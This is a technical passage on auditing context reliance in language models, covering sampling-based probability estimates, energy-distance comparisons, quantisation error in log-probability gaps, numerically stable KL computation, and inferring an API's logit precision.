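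A token bias can help with one-token answers at a temperature of 1. Adding 7 to the logit of "Lyon" multiplies its odds by about 1,100, which raises a probability of 0.0005 to 0.35. The auditor can estimate the raised probability from a hundred draws, then divide its odds by the same factor to recover the original odds.

Radvand and colleagues tested whether a given model had written a text, using sampling to estimate hidden probabilities. With 1,000 samples, the test did almost as well as with exact probabilities in most settings, though some settings may need more samples. But the test averages over all the tokens in a text, so errors at individual tokens partly cancel, which doesn't happen in a context comparison that depends on one word.

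Longer answers need a different approach because the same ten-token sentence may never appear twice in the samples. The auditor can sort the answers by meaning and count how many name Lyon, regardless of wording. Estimating the probability of one exact sentence would require prefill and a new set of samples for each token. At 1,000 samples per token, a ten-token sentence would take 20,000 samples, half with the context and half without.

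OpenAI's chat API returns up to 128 answers per request and charges for all their tokens, including hidden reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens, so 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each, including reasoning, would cost $10. Leave-one-out ablation of a 98-sentence context takes 99 runs, so it would cost about $500 with 1,000 answers per run.

Sampling has one advantage over returned log-probabilities. Each answer follows new reasoning, so the counts estimate an average over the hidden reasoning, which a single returned value can't do. But the counts also depend on the provider's sampling settings. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* claimed that OpenAI had fixed top-p at 0.98 for some GPT-5 models. That setting limits each choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 98%. An answer outside that set would never appear, however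 many samples the auditor took.

### Comparing the texts themselves

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares the meaning of sampled answers without sorting them into categories. Its method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), replaces one word of the prompt with a similar word and samples answers to both versions. It then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should get similar embeddings, so a change in wording alone has little effect on the comparison.

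The size of the effect is the energy distance:

E = 2 · D(original, edited) − D(original, original) − D(edited, edited)

Each D is the average distance between pairs of answers from the two groups in brackets. The paper describes these averages as similarities, which would reverse the sign. Answers to the same prompt also differ by chance, and subtracting the last two terms removes that variation. A significance test then checks whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. The same procedure works if the edit removes a whole passage.

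An embedding model may place "The capital of France is Lyon" and "The capital of France is Paris" close together, since they differ by only one word, even though that word determines whether the answer is correct. Like JSD, the energy distance has no direction, so someone has to read the answers to learn what changed. Rauba and colleagues mostly illustrate the method with examples, such as a legal question whose answers were sensitive to a person's name. They had no known correct scores to compare its results with.

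Another text-only approach avoids calls to the proprietary model when explaining an answer. Rezaee and colleagues first collect many prompts and responses from the model and train a smaller one to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. They use it to train a second network, which marks the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence in the response. Each explanation then takes one pass through the second network. But each proprietary model requires its own data collection and training, and the result is observational, as the researchers acknowledge. A sentence can fit a response well without having influenced it. If the answer is Lyon and two passages name Lyon, both fit, whichever one the model used. Testing for influence would require removing a passage from the real model's context and asking again.

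### An open model in its place

An auditor can score the answer with an open model on their own computer, in one pass with the context and one without. This lets them score a fixed answer, see whole distributions and get repeatable runs, none of which the API allows. As with Bouke's separate scorers, though, the scores measure how much the open model depends on the context, rather than how much the proprietary model does.

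Rauba and colleagues' results suggest that this dependence can differ widely between models. They ranked the words of a clinical prompt by their effect on each of seven models' answers, then compared the rankings. GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of between −0.07 and 0.04 with each of the five open models' rankings, and 0.14 with GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 agreed somewhat better with Mistral 7B, at 0.38. These figures come from one prompt, and random variation in the sampled answers would lower the correlations even between models that behaved alike. Still, they don't support using an open model to explain which words influenced GPT-4. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found much closer agreement, but between models of the same family.

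An open scorer is therefore better for checking whether a source supports an answer than for explaining how a proprietary model produced it. The auditor should run a fixed copy of the scorer locally, because most of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were in open-weight models hosted by other companies.

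## Quantised models

A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits. Many people who run open models on their own computers therefore use a quantised copy, made by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Comparing output probabilities with and without context needs no gradients, so it works on the quantised copy too. But the result describes the copy, and an auditor may want to know about the original.

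Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how much quantisation changes a model, so it is easy to confuse two comparisons:

- **Effect of context:** one model, scored with and without the context.
- **Effect of quantisation:** the original and its copy, scored on the same text.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose the original model gives an answer a log-probability of −0.5 with a passage and −3.0 without it, and the copy gives −0.7 and −3.1. The gap is 2.5 nats in the original and 2.4 in the copy. Quantisation lowered the first score by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. The 0.1 that both runs share cancels in the subtraction, and the extra 0.1 in the run with the passage remains. In general,

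gap(copy) − gap(original) = e(with) − e(without)

where e is the copy's log-probability minus the original's in the same run. An answer could lose 2 nats in both runs without changing the gap at all.

The more strongly the errors in the two scores are correlated, the more they cancel in the gap. If both errors have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the error in the gap has standard deviation σ·√(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.45σ when ρ = 0.9 and 1.41σ when ρ = 0. When ρ is below 0.5, the gap is less accurate than either score alone.

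An error that is the same in both runs' logits does not cancel completely either. In the running example, suppose quantisation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Lyon" in both runs. The probability of "Lyon" rises from 0.05 to 0.08 without the false passage and from 0.65 to 0.75 with it. The second rise is proportionally smaller because a high probability has less room to grow, so the gap falls from 2.56 to 2.24, while the JSD rises from 0.23 to 0.27. The log-odds of Lyon against Paris change by 3.66 between the two runs in both the original and the quantised copy, so comparing the log-odds of two answers removes this error.

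Quantisation error matters most when the context effect is small. An error of 0.1 nats is 4% of the gap for "Lyon" under the false passage, but it is larger than the 0.09-nat gap for "Paris" under the true passage.

### How far a copy is from its original

The number of bits sets how many values a weight can take (16 for a 4-bit weight), but the rounding error also depends on where those values are placed. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 1.2. A grid symmetric about zero has to cover −1.2 to 1.2, so its steps are 1.2 times as wide as those of a grid fitted to the actual range, and the variance of the rounding error is 1.44 times as large. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B needed 7.0 bits per weight with symmetric grids to match the fidelity it reached at 5.5 bits with fitted grids.

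The paper measures fidelity as the probability that the two models share, Σᵥ min( p(v), q(v) ), where p is the original model's next-token distribution and q is the quantised copy's. If it is 95%, quantisation has moved 5% of the probability from some tokens to others. The table gives the paper's results for several quantisation methods, with KL divergence in nats per token. Both measures cover only the original model's ten most probable tokens.

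| Model | Method | Bits per weight | KL | Shared probability | Benchmark score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SLQ | 5.59 | 0.004 | 99.4% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QTIP | 4 | 0.017 | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | 4.16 | 0.028 | 93.8% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QTIP | 3 | 0.051 | 91.7% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | YAQA | 4 | 0.015 | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | QTIP | 4 | 0.024 | 95.4% | 99.9% |

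The 3-bit copy's predictions differ from the original model's by about as much as adding the true passage changes the model's prediction for the capital of France (a KL of 0.05).

Moving 5% of the probability has little effect on an answer that starts at 0.65. But "Lyon" has a probability of 0.05 without the passage, and if all the moved probability went to it, its log-probability would rise by 0.69 nats. Errors in the gap are therefore likely to come mainly from the run where the answer has a low probability, usually the one without context.

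Helcig and colleagues also report that six models kept their original accuracy as long as the KL stayed below 0.01. This was true for reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and retrieval (finding a fact in a long text), and retrieval was the most robust. However, the researchers changed the models by adding random noise to the weights, not by quantising them. A model can also exceed 0.01 without a collapse in accuracy, since both copies of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table do so and keep at least 99.5% of their score. The smaller model loses more at a KL of 0.017 than the larger one does at 0.024, so the same KL can affect models differently.

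### Values on different scales

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) report far larger values in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They compared 50 popular models with their quantised copies on 10,000 texts from the Pile and found a median KL of 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit copies and 0.49 for 4-bit ones. On the same scale, fine-tuning changed a model by 0.40, and two randomly chosen models differed by 2.2.

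A bit is 0.69 nats and an English token is typically about 4 bytes, so 0.49 bits per byte is roughly 1.4 nats per token. This is 50 to 80 times the values in the table for Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits.

The way Kishino and colleagues estimate KL may explain much of this, because it is very sensitive to errors that accumulate over a text. They take each whole text's log-likelihood under the two models, subtract the averages over texts and over models, and halve the mean squared difference, rather than averaging the divergence at each token. Suppose quantisation shifts every token's log-probability by 0.1 nats in texts of 243 tokens. If all the shifts within a text go the same way, upwards in some texts and downwards in others, each total shifts by 24 nats. Half the square of that is 295, or 1.2 nats per token. If the direction is random at each token, the total typically shifts by only 1.6 nats,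 and the estimate is 0.005 nats per token.

Kishino and colleagues found evidence of such shared errors. They measured how similarly 8-bit quantisation changed the texts' log-likelihoods in different models, on a scale where 1 means that it changed them in exactly the same proportions. The average was 0.98 among Llama 2 models, 0.96 among Mistral models and 0.91 among Llama 3 models, but 0.67 among models chosen regardless of family. Quantisation error thus depends partly on the text being scored, which is encouraging for context comparisons, because both runs score the same answer. But the texts had no added context, so the result does not show that the error stays the same when a passage comes first. The error's dependence on the text is also a reason for caution about using random noise to simulate quantisation.

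The error varied more between models than one would expect from the medians. For 8-bit copies, the mean error was 0.80 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 1.9, although Kishino and colleagues describe the variance as low.

### Larger errors where the model is uncertain

An average also hides differences between tokens. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) gave an original model and a 3-bit copy the same partly written solutions to competition mathematics problems and calculated the KL at every token. They then averaged the KL separately for each token that the copy had chosen. The averages were highest for words that change the direction of an argument, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest for mathematical symbols and formatting.

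Part of this contrast may come from the grouping. If quantisation makes "Wait" too probable at some position, the copy is more likely to produce "Wait" there, which links the word to positions with a high KL. This problem does not affect a second result, a rank correlation of 0.92 between the KL at a position and the original model's entropy, which measures how evenly that model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Quantisation therefore changed the predictions most where the original model was uncertain.

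This could keep the errors in the two runs from cancelling, because a useful passage makes the model less uncertain. In the earlier example of ten equally likely cities, the entropy falls from 2.30 nats to 0.14 when a true passage raises Paris to 0.98. If quantisation error rises with entropy, it will be much larger in the run without context. The gap between the runs should be more reliable when the model is about equally confident in both, as when a false passage replaces one firm answer with another.

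Rounding in the attention layers may also cause errors that depend on context. Helcig and colleagues measured the sensitivity of each part of Qwen3 8B and found that rounding most easily damaged the parts that compute keys and values. The model uses these keys and values to draw on earlier tokens, so rounding them coarsely might weaken or distort a passage's effect. Helcig and colleagues used general text and did not test this.

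The choice between fixed and newly written answers matters more for a quantised model. Helcig and colleagues fed 6,531 tokens written by Qwen3 8B to a 5.7-bit copy, and the two models had the same most probable token at 98.1% of positions. When the copy writes its own text, each of the remaining differences can change what follows. Lotfi and colleagues found that 3-bit quantisation of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model cut its accuracy on the mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average chain of thought from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the quantised model had reached the right answer earlier in the chain but did not give it at the end. If such a model fails to give an answer contained in a supplied passage, the cause may be unrelated to the passage.

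### Size without direction

People often take a low KL between a copy and its original as a sign of quality. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, using 28 copies of Qwen3.6 35B and 41 copies of Devstral Small 2 24B. They measured KL over the whole vocabulary on Wikipedia text, with 512 tokens of context. Their values are therefore more comparable to those of Helcig and colleagues than to bits per byte, but the two sets of KL values are still not interchangeable.

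Across all the copies, those with a higher KL tended to have lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among copies close to the original (a KL of up to 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral), the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

The researchers chose these limits so that the correlation below them would not be significant, which makes the result partly circular. They therefore repeated the test on all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. However, a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation, and this group included only about 20 copies of each model.

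Their explanation separates the number of changed results from their direction. If a copy and its original disagree on whether D of N questions are answered correctly, and the copy is right in a fraction f of those cases, then

score(copy) = score(original) + D · (2f − 1) / N

With 100 disagreements in 1,000 questions, the copy's score stays the same if f is 0.5 and falls by two percentage points if f is 0.4. Among the copies closest to the original, KL had a rank correlation with the number of disagreements of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with f were −0.14 and −0.41, and neither was significant. KL was therefore still informative in this narrow range, but mostly about how often the results changed.

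For the same reason, a KL divergence of 0.02 between a quantised copy and its original does not show whether the copy exaggerates or understates the effect of passages.

### When the KL calculation is wrong

KL can never be negative, but software can return a negative value for it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 1.5B with two 8-bit copies on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, using the standard KL function in the machine-learning library PyTorch. With 16-bit arithmetic, the function returned a negative value for 30.2% of tokens with one copy and 12.3% with the other, and the average KL was 19.0% and 4.4% too low, respectively.

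Rounding error can exceed the KL divergence between two similar distributions because its positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For the two-token distributions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.501, 0.499), the terms are −0.000999 and +0.001001, and their sum is 0.000002. The 16-bit format FP16 stores numbers around 0.5 in steps of 0.0002 to 0.0005, so rounding can change each term by far more than that sum. The problem gets worse as the quantised copy gets closer to the original.

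Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, leaves their cause unfixed and pushes the average upwards because the positive errors remain. Correcting the function alone is not enough either. When Yang and colleagues gave a corrected version the same rounded probabilities, 16.9% and 7.5% of the values were still negative, because the probabilities had been rounded before the function received them.

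They recommend calculating KL from the logits. If a and c are the logits of the two models and q is the softmax of c, the calculation is

wⱼ = (aⱼ − cⱼ) − ln Σᵢ qᵢ · e^(aᵢ − cᵢ)

KL = Σⱼ qⱼ · ( wⱼ · e^wⱼ − e^wⱼ + 1 )

Here wⱼ is the log-ratio of the two probabilities of token j. The part −e^wⱼ + 1 sums to zero over the vocabulary, so it does not change the total, but it makes every term at least zero, which removes the cancellation between positive and negative terms. The published version uses 64-bit arithmetic and special functions for values near zero, and its results matched the 64-bit reference on every token. A simpler precaution is to convert the logits to 64 bits before the softmax and keep that format throughout.

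These errors matter little when a passage changes the answer from Paris to Lyon, but they can put small effects, such as those of removing single sentences, in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues showed this by quantising one layer at a time and ranking the 28 layers by the resulting KL. The standard function gave a negative average for 24 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. Calculating the KL from the logits put every pair in the right order. The JSD consists of two KL divergences, so it needs the same care.

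A model can give slightly different logits for the same text depending on whether it processes the text in one pass or reuses stored values, as some leave-one-out shortcuts do. Correct arithmetic on the logits cannot remove this difference. In BF16, another 16-bit format, Yang and colleagues measured a KL of 0.0011 between the two ways of running the same model. A researcher should therefore use the same procedure for the runs with and without context.

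### Working out a served model's precision

Users of a commercial API usually cannot see which number formats the provider uses. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, recover one of them from a single API call. If the model stored its logits in a coarse format, adding back w, the constant by which logits and log-probabilities differ, should turn all 20 log-probabilities into numbers that the format can represent. The method searches for that constant:

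1. Start with the coarsest format and list all the values it can represent. BF16 has 65,536.
2. Treat each value in turn as the first token's logit, which gives one candidate for w.
3. Add the candidate to the other 19 log-probabilities, and discard it if any result is not close to a value in the format.
4. If a candidate survives, report that format. Otherwise, try the next finer one, and report the 32-bit format FP32 if none fits.

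In one example from *precision extraction*, an online article about the method, the first two log-probabilities are −1.0124 and −2.3718. Adding 3.1374 gives 2.125 and 0.7656, both BF16 values, and adding the same constant to the other tokens' log-probabilities also gives BF16 values.

The results suggest that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used FP32 logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The providers have not confirmed this. In tests on a small model with known formats, the method confused two 8-bit formats in 11% of cases.

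The logits' number format limits how small a context effect an auditor can measure. Between 16 and 32, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. In that range, a change of 0.09, like the gap for "Paris" with the true passage, could show up as either 0 or 0.125. Averaging over differently worded prompts would help, because the rounding would differ between them.

The method does not detect quantised weights. A model with 4-bit weights can compute its logits in BF16, and the result would be BF16. Adding noise to the returned values stops the method from working, and rescaling the logits in FP32 can make a coarse format look like FP32. For an open-weight model on someone else's server, an auditor could instead compare average log-probabilities with those of a full-precision copy, using the test that Chauvin and colleagues developed for noisy APIs. But a difference could also come from the provider's hardware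 or software.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measured how much a model relies on its context before and after quantisation. The closest result, that retrieval accuracy survives added noise, shows only that the right answer usually stays on top. The earlier finding that Llama models of different sizes largely agree on which sentences matter is also encouraging, since a 4-bit copy probably resembles its original more than a much smaller model does. A direct test would not be difficult:

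1. Take an open model and make copies at 8, 4 and 3 bits with at least two quantisation methods.
2. Collect questions with four kinds of passage: one that contradicts what the model knows, one that confirms it, one that supplies a missing fact, and an irrelevant one of similar length.
3. Fix an answer to each question, and score it with and without the passage in the original and in every copy.
4. Subtract the original's gap from each copy's gap.
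5. Repeat some of the original's runs on different hardware to measure the noise.

The average of the differences in step 4 would show whether quantisation makes models rely more or less on their context, and the spread would show how far to trust a single result. If the standard deviation were 0.3 nats, 1,000 questions would give the average to within about 0.02 nats. The irrelevant passages would show whether longer input changes the error regardless of its content. Comparing confirmed facts with missing ones would test whether the error is larger when the model starts out uncertain.

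The same runs could test the method's practical uses. A researcher could remove one passage at a time and check whether the copy ranks the passages in the same order as the original, or score the RAGTruth answers and check whether the copy finds unsupported sentences as well as the original does. A copy might pass both tests even if all its gaps were 10% too small, because neither test depends on the absolute size of the gap.
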